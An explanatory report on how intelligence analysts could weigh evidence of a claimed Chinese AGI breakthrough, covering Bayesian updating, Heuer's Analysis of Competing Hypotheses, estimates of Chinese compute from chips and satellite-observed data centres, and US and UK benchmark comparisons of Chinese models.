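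Such differences have limits. An analyst who starts at zero will stay there whatever the evidence, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. This happens often enough that Karvetski and Mandel had to adjust the answers of nearly a third of their participants, who had treated at least one uncertain expression as meaning 0% or 100%. Analysts also should not count the same fact twice. If the starting 2% already reflects China's data centre construction, the new cluster counts only to the extent that it was unexpected. An analyst who cannot name the comparison behind a starting figure should give colleagues' figures some weight.

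### Signals and noise

Collectors receive far more information than analysts can use. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) remains the standard account of why the Japanese attack of 1941 surprised the United States. She called evidence that points to a particular danger a signal, and the mass of irrelevant or contradictory information around it noise. American agencies had plenty of signals but failed to pick them out because much of the noise supported other expectations.

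In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers intercepted the message and translated it in October. Tokyo was also asking its consulates elsewhere about ships, so a message of this general kind was likely whether or not Japan planned to attack Hawaii. The request to divide the harbor into areas was unusual and therefore stronger evidence, but the rest of the message had only a modest likelihood ratio. The message looks damning now because, as Wohlstetter warned, people who know the outcome forget how well the evidence once fitted other possibilities.

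*Intelligence analysis connecting the dots* similarly cautions that some information never becomes evidence for anything. A video of two men carrying black backpacks at the 2013 Boston Marathon became important because it suggested what might have happened, but on another day the same video would not have been evidence of anything.

A striking report is also weaker evidence when analysts are watching many laboratories. The worked example assumed that they were already watching one particular laboratory. Suppose instead that they watch twenty, each with an independent 10% chance of producing a false report of AGI during the year. The chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The news that "an employee of a Chinese laboratory says it has AGI" should therefore barely affect anyone's view of China as a whole, because a report like it would probably appear even if no laboratory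 had AGI. An official who sees only that report, without learning that the other nineteen laboratories produced none, will easily overrate it.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

Some evidence is weak because the other side can produce it at will. The political scientist Robert Jervis based *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) on this point. He used "signal" differently from Wohlstetter, to mean a statement or action whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note or a public promise. A deceitful government can send the same signals as an honest one. Jervis contrasted signals with indices, which observers believe because they seem tied to the other side's real capabilities or intentions.

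A Chinese official's announcement of AGI would be a signal in Jervis's sense. It would be easy to make whether true or false, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 unless the speaker would face serious consequences if it were exposed as false. If the laboratory let outsiders set difficult new problems and its system solved them while the outsiders watched, that would be an index of ability, because a weak system could not do it. The outsiders would still need to make sure that no one was helping the system.

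An index proves only the thing it is tied to. A working cluster is an index of computing power, since a company cannot run a model on chips it does not have. Analysts who also treat it as an index of AGI are mistaken, because a company can train a mediocre model on a large cluster.

Jervis also argued that an index loses value once the other side learns that observers rely on it. If American analysts judged a laboratory's progress by its electricity use, the laboratory could run useless calculations overnight. Doing so would cost money and use up chip time, so electricity use would still be harder to fake than a press release, but it could be faked. A sensible likelihood ratio therefore accounts for who might want to fake the evidence and how hard that would be for them. China may equally want to hide a success, in which case analysts also have to weigh the missing evidence.

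### Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Many intelligence analysts learn Heuer's method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), instead of multiplying ratios. Heuer designed it to counter a common habit. An analyst picks the explanation that seems most likely, finds that the evidence fits it, and stops, without noticing that the same evidence fits other explanations equally well. ACH has eight steps:

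1. Analysts from different backgrounds list the possible hypotheses. They keep any that lack support but that no evidence has disproved. A deception, for instance, should leave little trace if it is going well.
2. They list the evidence and arguments, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but do not.
3. They draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Taking one row at a time, they mark whether the evidence is consistent with each hypothesis.
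4. They reword or combine hypotheses where necessary, and delete evidence that does not help to choose between them.
5. They read down the columns and try to reject hypotheses. The one with the least evidence *against* it is probably the most likely.
6. They check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if those items were wrong or planted.
7. They report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, including the less likely ones.
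8. They name future events that would show that the conclusion was wrong.

The table below applies the third step to an invented file on a Chinese laboratory. C means consistent and I means inconsistent.

| Evidence | Real breakthrough | Near parity | Copying | Exaggeration or error | Strong but narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory has a large new cluster | C | C | C | C | C |
| It has stopped publishing | C | C | C | C | C |
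| An engineer says that it has AGI | C | C | C | C | C |
| A leaked record shows its model solving new mathematics problems that defeat every American model | C | I | I | I | C |
| It pays for an American model to write its software | I | C | C | C | C |
| Outside testers reproduce the scores it published for its public models | C | C | C | I | C |
| **Items against** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **0** |

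The first three rows are the most likely to alarm an official, but they fit every explanation. Only the leaked record, the purchase of an American model and the outside tests help to distinguish between the explanations, and they favour a strong but narrow system. A laboratory with AGI would presumably use its own model to write software, whereas one that excelled only at mathematics might not.

The sixth step shows that this result is fragile because it depends on how two items of evidence are read. If the leaked record is a forgery, no evidence counts against near parity or copying either, and the table no longer favours the narrow system. If the programmers are simply using an American tool out of habit, a real breakthrough ties with the narrow system instead. The agencies should check those two items rather than collect more reports from engineers, which would not change the result.

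ACH also loses information. In the worked example, the cluster, the silence and the engineer together raised the probability from 2% to 33%, but the fourth step would delete all three because they are consistent with every hypothesis. Marking evidence C for "consistent" doesn't distinguish between evidence that a hypothesis makes very likely and evidence that it merely allows. To fix this, Heuer suggested writing in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Analysts who do this have most of what they need to apply Bayes' rule.

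The method also doesn't use starting probabilities. In the table, a real breakthrough and steady progress to near parity tie with one item against each, although steady progress would have been much more likely before anyone saw the evidence. Heuer told analysts to overrule the table when it conflicts with their judgement and to add whatever they had left out, but none of the eight steps requires them to ask how often such breakthroughs happen.

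### Whether the method improves judgement

Analysts used ACH for years before anyone tested it properly, and the results since have mostly been disappointing. The most relevant experiment is in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (2019), for which Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two groups. One group had half a day's training in ACH and used it on a test problem, while the other used whatever approach it liked.

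The problem concerned a man captured in a fictional region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts learned twelve facts about him, such as his language and whether he had a job, and how common each was in each tribe. They had to say which tribe he probably came from. If the facts were independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda, the second-largest tribe.

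Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose the Conda (36%), as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%), a difference far too small to show that ACH affected the choice. Only 12% of the ACH group used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 52% of the untrained group. One would expect this weakness from a method that ignores starting probabilities, and it would matter a great deal in judging a claim as improbable as a sudden Chinese breakthrough.

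The training had some effect on how analysts worked. Those using ACH were more likely to list all the relevant evidence (92% against 68%) and to consider how diagnostic it was (80% against 32%). But their final conclusion matched their own table only 64% of the time, and just five of the 25 followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. The experiment arguably tested half a day's training more than the method itself, though agencies have to rely on the method as their analysts actually use it. Over half of the untrained analysts also drew a table like Heuer's without being told to, which made the two groups more alike. With only 25 people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

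Later studies also found no benefit from analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check and reports from two informants with Admiralty grades, which is closer to real intelligence than exact percentages are. ACH did not make the participants' judgements more coherent. Participants also moved too little in response to the evidence, whether or not they used ACH. Their own estimates of its reliability implied probabilities averaging 33 percentage points from an even chance, but their answers, once adjusted to add up to 100%, averaged only 13 points away. People can therefore underreact to a strong report even if they overcount several weak ones.

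ACH might still help analysts resist pressure from the people they work for, which would be valuable in an office whose director has taken a public position on AI policy. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested ACH in a similar situation. Their participants were 159 psychologists and psychology students acting as expert witnesses in a child abuse case, supposedly hired by the defence, the prosecution side or the court. Those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the child's statement than those working for the prosecution side did, and ACH made no significant difference. The comparison group was also following a German standard that requires experts to consider alternative hypotheses, so the study shows only that ACH added little to that standard.

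*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) with a step-by-step version of Bayes' rule and found that neither improved accuracy or helped people deal with correlated evidence. Combining several people's probabilities afterwards, and correcting them so that they added up properly, produced large gains in accuracy.

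Software that accounts for dependence between pieces of evidence may do better. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, tested a system in which small teams build a Bayesian network, a diagram of what causes what with a probability attached to each link. The software then combines the probabilities, allowing for shared causes. Across 256 participants, teams using the system beat individuals with ordinary office software by between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations on each of three problems, at least one of which required handling dependent evidence. Korb and colleagues tested their own system on problems they had written, and they compared teams with individuals, so teamwork explains an unknown part of the gain. The problems also supplied the correct probabilities, which nobody could supply for a Chinese laboratory.

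Training in probability has a more modest but better-tested record. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which less than an hour of training improved the accuracy of forecasts by 6 to 11%. On this evidence, an agency preparing for a report of Chinese AGI would do well to train its analysts in probability, have several of them judge the evidence separately, and combine their answers. It could keep Heuer's table to check that nobody has forgotten a rival explanation.

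### The charge of false precision

Many analysts dislike putting numbers on judgements like these. A figure of 33% sounds like a measurement, but every input in the worked example was a guess. A president who hears it may not ask where it came from. An analyst could also choose ratios that produce the answer a superior wants, and the arithmetic would make the result look neutral.

The objection is right that the inputs are rough. If each of the three ratios could be half or twice the stated value, the final probability could be anywhere from 6% to 80%. But an analyst who writes that the reports are "concerning but inconclusive" is relying on the same guesses. If the analyst is more worried after the engineer's report than before it, they have given the report some weight and decided, perhaps without noticing, whether it was independent of the silence. Leaving those weights unstated doesn't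 make them more accurate, and it prevents anyone else from finding the mistake. Stating the range of 6% to 80% also lets a president see how little the evidence settles.

Specialists in judgement have mostly favoured using numbers. In an article published by the CIA, the two designers of an Israeli experiment in decision analysis recall believing that properly trained analysts could make "fairly sensible quantitative judgments" of probability, though they also describe their enthusiasm at the time as naive. *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science*, by Dhami, Mandel and colleagues, recommends that agencies explore numerical probabilities wherever feasible.

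Numbers are most useful when forecasters can compare them with outcomes, as they did in the tournaments, but there have been no confirmed cases of AGI. For a Chinese breakthrough, the numbers are therefore mainly useful within the agencies, where analysts can use them to find disagreements. Suppose a CIA analyst gives the engineer's report a ratio of 10, and a colleague at an Energy Department laboratory gives it 1.5. They can ask the officer who met the engineer whether the engineer saw the test results himself or heard about them from someone else.

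## Evidence from chips, power and data centres

In the worked example, a large new cluster tripled the odds of a breakthrough but raised its probability to only 6%. Analysts will still watch clusters closely, because compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is the hardest part of a laboratory's work to hide. A finished model fits on a few disks, but the chips that trained it come from a handful of factories, often cross a border, and end up in data centres that use as much electricity as a town and release nearly all of it as heat.

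To estimate a laboratory's compute, an analyst first estimates how many chips China makes, imports and smuggles. The analyst then finds the data centres under construction and works out their power and cooling, infers from all this how many chips are installed, and then estimates how much compute one laboratory can use. An error at any step affects every later step.

Because chips differ in speed, researchers usually count them in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. This measure leaves out memory, the connections between chips and software quality, so it tends to overstate what Chinese chips achieve in practice.

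### Chips made, bought and smuggled

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and increasingly depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to make them. Outsiders cannot count the chips as they leave the factory, so *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates Huawei's output from its supply of the scarcest component, high-bandwidth memory. These are stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The paper adds up the memory Huawei could get from each source and calculates how many AI chips it would support.

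Researchers estimate Huawei's 2026 total at 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. Half of the 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity, and about 430,000 others depend on foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. It is equivalent in computing power to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which is less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce this year. The top of the researchers' range is 6%.

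The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a lower estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, which the Hudson Institute quotes as the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. By Epoch AI's ratings, a B300 equals about 3.4 H100s, so the range is roughly 210,000 to 540,000 H100-equivalents. Two competent groups' estimates of a well-studied company's output in the same year therefore differ by a factor of 1.6 to 4.

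China's past chip output is a poor guide to what it can make alone. When engineers took apart Huawei's main 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, they found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The best mass-production process at SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. A sudden rise in Chinese memory production would therefore be better evidence of China's future compute than a new Huawei chip design.

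Legal imports should be easier to count, since the Commerce Department issues the licences and customs offices record shipments. Chinese buyers imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, before Washington restricted it. Permission to sell the stronger H200 could matter more. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that a cap in the American rules would allow about 900,000 of them. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so these sales alone would match Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a larger figure of three million and concludes that China could not produce that much compute itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But the approvals had led to no deliveries when The Cipher Brief reported on them,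 so counting licences as chips could wrongly double an analyst's estimate of China's new supply.

Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. One starts from indictments and press investigations of chips that went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, and gives a median of about 530,000. The other starts from the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sold, and gives a median of about 700,000.

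The agreement is encouraging, but the range is wide mostly because the researchers had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. They used values from 10% to 80%, with a middle value of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Missing chips in the known cases add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If every allegation were true, the total would be 350,000 at the highest detection rate and 2.8 million at the lowest.

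Other evidence confirms that the smuggling trade is large, but not how large it is. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces, found 132 listings for banned chips, and inferred a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though countries' trade records often differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

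Epoch AI's numbers imply that China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and had between 1.5 and 2.8 million including smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached about 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI services need. The writer's colleague had independently reached 2.7 million by adding up chips, including foreign ones that Chinese companies rent. The article acknowledges that these two estimates could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

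None of this establishes what the American government knows. ChinaTalk merely hopes that Washington secretly keeps a credible estimate of its own.

### What a building shows

Data centres are easier to find than chips. China has about 24 gigawatts of operating data-centre capacity and the United States has 56, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). Chinese companies have another 50 gigawatts under construction or announced. New sites typically take 12 to 18 months to build, which gives satellite analysts some warning.

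Announced capacity is a poor guide to what has been built. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* describes Envision's Galaxy campus in Ulanqab as designed for up to a million AI chips and more than two gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports that the company had finished the first 120 megawatts (MW) by September and planned 800 MW by the end of 2027. Trivium China (2026) found in May that operating projects made up only 7.46% of planned investment in AI computing in Inner Mongolia.

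National power figures can also overstate China's AI capacity, because most data centres do ordinary work such as hosting websites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that over 80% of data-centre power went to uses other than AI. If all 24 gigawatts of China's data-centre power ran AI chips as efficient as those at Huawei's largest known site, the country would have about 11 million H100-equivalents, four times the ChinaTalk estimate.

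Close study of a single site gives better results. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to follow Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, from the first land clearing in October 2023. In March 2026, Building 4 had cooling towers but no visible water vapour above them, and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI did not yet count it as fully working. By 12 May, cars were parked outside and some of the fans had left coloured smears in the image. Spinning fans leave these smears because a satellite records different colours a moment apart. At an Alibaba site in Hebei, Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* identified idle cooling units by the snow in their fan openings, which warm air from a working unit would have melted.

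The number and size of the cooling units show how much heat a site can remove, and therefore roughly how much electricity its computers can use. The researchers estimated 286 MW for four buildings at Horinger, three of them in operation. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that they checked this against the capacity of the electrical substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). A large error is unlikely because the three figures are similar and come from separate pieces of equipment. However, all three measure capacity, and a site may run well below it.

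Satellite images don't show the chips inside the buildings, so the researchers inferred from Huawei's sales that Horinger held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. They also reduced their estimate of the buildings' capacity to match a local report that about 76% of racks were in use. This gave 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of power for the computers. If the same halls held the newest Nvidia chips, which Xataka says are about 2.5 times as efficient, the true figure would be around 200,000. An intercepted delivery note identifying the chips could therefore improve the estimate more than another satellite image.

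Heat and electricity data can help when pictures don't reveal enough. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using infrared imaging to find large computing sites behind plain walls, and grid data, perhaps obtained by spying, to estimate how many calculations a site performs. It warns that energy readings may catch only large sites, and it describes ways to conceal heat and power use. Grid data can also understate the power use of a site that isn't hidden. For example, Galaxy's wind farms should supply over 60% of the electricity for its first two phases, which data from the public grid alone would miss.

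Learning who uses a site is harder still. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another Inner Mongolian campus at 123,000 H100-equivalents but says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. There must also be sites that nobody has identified. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque and the data cover only part of it.

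### From megawatts to a training run

Analysts can turn a site's power into the largest model that it could train. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The calculation multiplies four things:

**training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training**

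A site that draws 130 MW can run 100,000 H100s. Each chip uses up to 700 watts, or about 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling. It can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of this speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the site performs 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

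The power figure is fairly reliable for American chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* gives 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* attributes 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100-equivalents to OpenAI, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Huawei's chips need more power for the same computing capacity. Horinger uses 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, so a 130 MW Huawei site would have the computing capacity of about 60,000 H100s at most.

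The other assumptions matter as much. If the 100,000 chips ran at 25% of their peak speed for 60 days, they would perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 50% for 180 days, they would perform 7.8 × 10²⁶, six times as much. The table uses the original 40% and 90 days for known sites. The figure for Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, comes from Epoch AI's estimate that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

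| Site | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative 130 MW site | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Huawei, Horinger | 81,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 123,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| SpaceX, Colossus 2 | about 1,150,000 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

Outside estimates put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the Ulanqab site were used for nothing else and Huawei's software reached 40% utilisation, it could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about five days and one on the scale of Grok 4 in about four months. No similar comparison is possible for the leading closed models of 2026, which have no published training figures. An analyst who says that China lacks "frontier-scale" compute should therefore specify which year's frontier they mean.

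### "No frontier-scale compute, so no AGI"

Estimates like these support a simple argument against a report of Chinese AGI:

1. Training AGI takes at least as much compute as training the largest American models.
2. No Chinese laboratory can use that much compute.
3. A laboratory without it has no other way to obtain AGI.
4. Therefore no Chinese laboratory has AGI.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The first premise has some support. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and American laboratories with far more compute than any Chinese competitor have not built a system that everyone accepts as AGI. But nobody knows how much compute AGI requires, and better methods keep reducing the amount needed for any given ability.

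*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* cites an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in mid-2025 would take about 10²⁶ at the end of 2026, and Horinger could train it in roughly five weeks. Compute thresholds therefore go out of date quickly. DeepSeek's claims of low training costs drew attention to this possibility, but they need to be checked separately.

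Efficiency gains would remove an American lead only if a Chinese laboratory had methods that its rivals lacked. If every laboratory learns the same methods, those with more chips can use them to train still better models. To match a run on Colossus 2 in the same time, a laboratory using Horinger would need methods about 14 times as efficient, equal to roughly 2.4 years of progress at the usual rate. Keeping such an advance secret would be remarkable, but the breakthrough hypothesis proposes exactly that. An analyst who assumes that all laboratories have equally efficient methods therefore rules out one of the most plausible forms of a breakthrough.

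The second premise looks fairly strong if a single start-up controls the chips, but weaker if the government does. China as a whole has at least 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the government took over 400,000 of them, it could carry out about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. Seizing that many would disrupt the companies using them, which analysts might notice.

A developer could spread the chips across several data centres, as Google did to train its first Gemini models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* considers a run divided among 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, and supposes that the split might add 30% to its cost. Each site would need only about as much power as 5,500 American homes, too little to stand out. Training across distant sites is less proven than training in one building, and the developer would still have to obtain 100,000 fast chips. *Mechanisms* therefore recommends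 tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on a search for secret data centres.

Chinese companies can also use chips outside China by renting them from cloud providers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure, several times China's domestic stock, is closer to a limit on what providers had available than to an estimate of what Chinese customers used. The range is so wide mainly because providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. The November export rule should make large rentals harder. It also gives Washington a reason to ask American cloud companies for records that would show a foreign training run far more directly than satellite images could.

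The third premise is the weakest, because training a model and running one are separate tasks. A laboratory that stole an American model's files would need no training run, and one that distilled a model might need a much smaller run than the original developer did. Either would count as copying rather than a breakthrough, but the laboratory would still have the capability. A laboratory can also improve an existing model's answers by letting it work longer on each problem, which uses compute after training has ended.

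Running models for users takes up chips that could otherwise be used for research and training. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and serving users. A Chinese company with 100,000 H100-equivalents and a popular chatbot may therefore have only half of them for research. The two uses look much alike from outside. Power readings might in principle distinguish them, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*, this would be difficult if a state were trying to disguise its work.

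Compute is much better evidence for the claim that China can run AGI at useful scale. Suppose each copy of a system needs the equivalent of eight H100s to work continuously. Horinger could then run about 10,000 copies, and the whole Chinese stock of perhaps 2.7 million H100-equivalents could run about 340,000 if it were used for nothing else. An efficient model might need far fewer chips per copy, and a slow, elaborate one far more. But if a source says that a secret system is already doing the work of tens of millions of people, analysts can reject the claim unless someone explains where the chips are or why each copy needs so few.

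Compute also helps analysts assess a claim that a lead will last. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024, and most of it goes to the United States. If a Chinese laboratory gained a lead through a clever method, American laboratories that learned the method could apply it with many more chips.

Compute is weaker evidence of whether AGI exists at all, and it can never confirm AGI on its own. In the worked example, 40% of laboratories with a breakthrough would have no large new cluster, compared with 80% of laboratories without a breakthrough. A thorough search that found no such cluster would therefore have a likelihood ratio of one half and would lower the starting probability from 2% to 1%. Analysts can rule out AGI for lack of compute only if they have good reason to think AGI needs some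 minimum amount and have accounted for chips held abroad, pooled between sites or running a copied model.

### The building at Semipalatinsk

American intelligence has misread a large technical site before, even with good pictures of it. In the 1970s, US satellites photographed a guarded complex at the Soviet nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence until 1977, and some of his analysts concluded that the Soviet Union was developing a particle-beam weapon there. Such a weapon would have fired subatomic particles at enemy missiles and, if it worked, might have undermined the American nuclear deterrent.

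*Aviation Week & Space Technology* published their case in May 1977. The article described a building about 200 metres long, with reinforced concrete walls about three metres thick, and workers preparing enormous steel spheres nearby. Keegan's analysts thought the spheres would contain small nuclear explosions to power the beam. Others in the government disagreed. The CIA had given the complex the neutral name URDF-3, for "unidentified research and development facility", and President Carter said publicly that he saw no likelihood of a Soviet breakthrough of this kind. The error was therefore made by one group of analysts rather than by American intelligence as a whole.

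After the Soviet Union collapsed and its scientists could speak more openly, accounts linked the complex to research on nuclear rocket engines, in which a reactor heats hydrogen and a nozzle expels it to produce thrust. Engineers testing such an engine would want a remote site, thick walls against radiation and strong vessels for large amounts of gas. The Air Force analysts had correctly identified the walls and spheres, but both were likely under either explanation, so neither was strong evidence for a beam weapon.

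The analysts could have considered at the time that the Soviet site was for testing nuclear rocket engines. The United States had tested such engines in Nevada until the early 1970s, so American engineers knew what the work required. The Soviet buildings may have looked too different from the American ones for analysts to see the resemblance. Even so, the analysts were choosing among the uses they could think of, and more pictures of the same walls would not have led them to think of the missing one.

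A guarded 300 MW data centre in Inner Mongolia would raise a similar problem. It might be used to train a new model, answer questions for ByteDance users or run simulations for weapons designers, or it might be half empty because the chips never came. Analysts could reasonably use the pictures to report its power capacity and when its cooling started, and to give a range for the number of chips inside. To say what any model trained there can do, they would need a copy of it, records of its tests or evidence of it at work.

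## Evidence from models, tests and observed use

Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a model. A government can therefore test these models directly instead of guessing at their abilities from the size of a data centre. To judge a secret system, analysts still have to infer its abilities from released models or look for its effects in the world.

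### Weights, paid access and published scores

Testers learn most when they have a model's weights. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, staff at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, downloaded it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on servers they controlled. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how they first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly. They could then ask it any question as often as they liked. Z.ai saw neither the questions nor the answers, so CAISI can use its private tests again on the next Chinese model. Testers with the weights can also work out how many chips one copy of a model needs, which helps in judging whether China could run it at useful scale.

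Many developers sell access to a model over the internet and keep the weights on their own machines. A tester who pays for access can measure what the service does, but can't be sure what produces the answers. The developer could change the model between two tests, or pass hard questions to a stronger model, possibly an American one. The developer also sees every question and could later train the model on them.

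A developer's own scores are weaker evidence still, because the developer chooses the tests, the settings and which results to publish. DeepSeek's figures for its V4 Pro model, released in April 2026, implied that it was about as capable as American models two months older. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests, some of them private, and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. An analyst with only DeepSeek's figures would have underestimated the American lead by about half a year.

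A developer's admission of weakness deserves more trust than a boast, because a company seeking customers has little reason to invent weaknesses. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, for example, it conceded that the model still trailed the best American models in overall performance.

### The measured gaps

CAISI combines many tests into one measure of ability, using a method that psychologists developed for marking examinations. The method assumes that each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and that

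**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI compares the release dates of Chinese and American models with similar scores.

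Every CAISI evaluation has found American models ahead. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Two months later, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's. Its abilities were uneven. It scored 93.1% on a mathematics test, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%, but 40% on a set of hacking exercises, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

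CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the first evaluation by declaring that "American AI dominates", a broader claim than any set of benchmarks can support. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a useful check because it does its own testing.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from problems for technically minded beginners to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

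AISI also ran longer tests, including "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as an American model released almost seven months earlier, a larger gap than on the short tasks. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it had few simulated networks and a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan.

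| Chinese model | Comparison | Closest American model | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China and US, overall | GPT-5 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | China and US, overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | China and US, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open and closed, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
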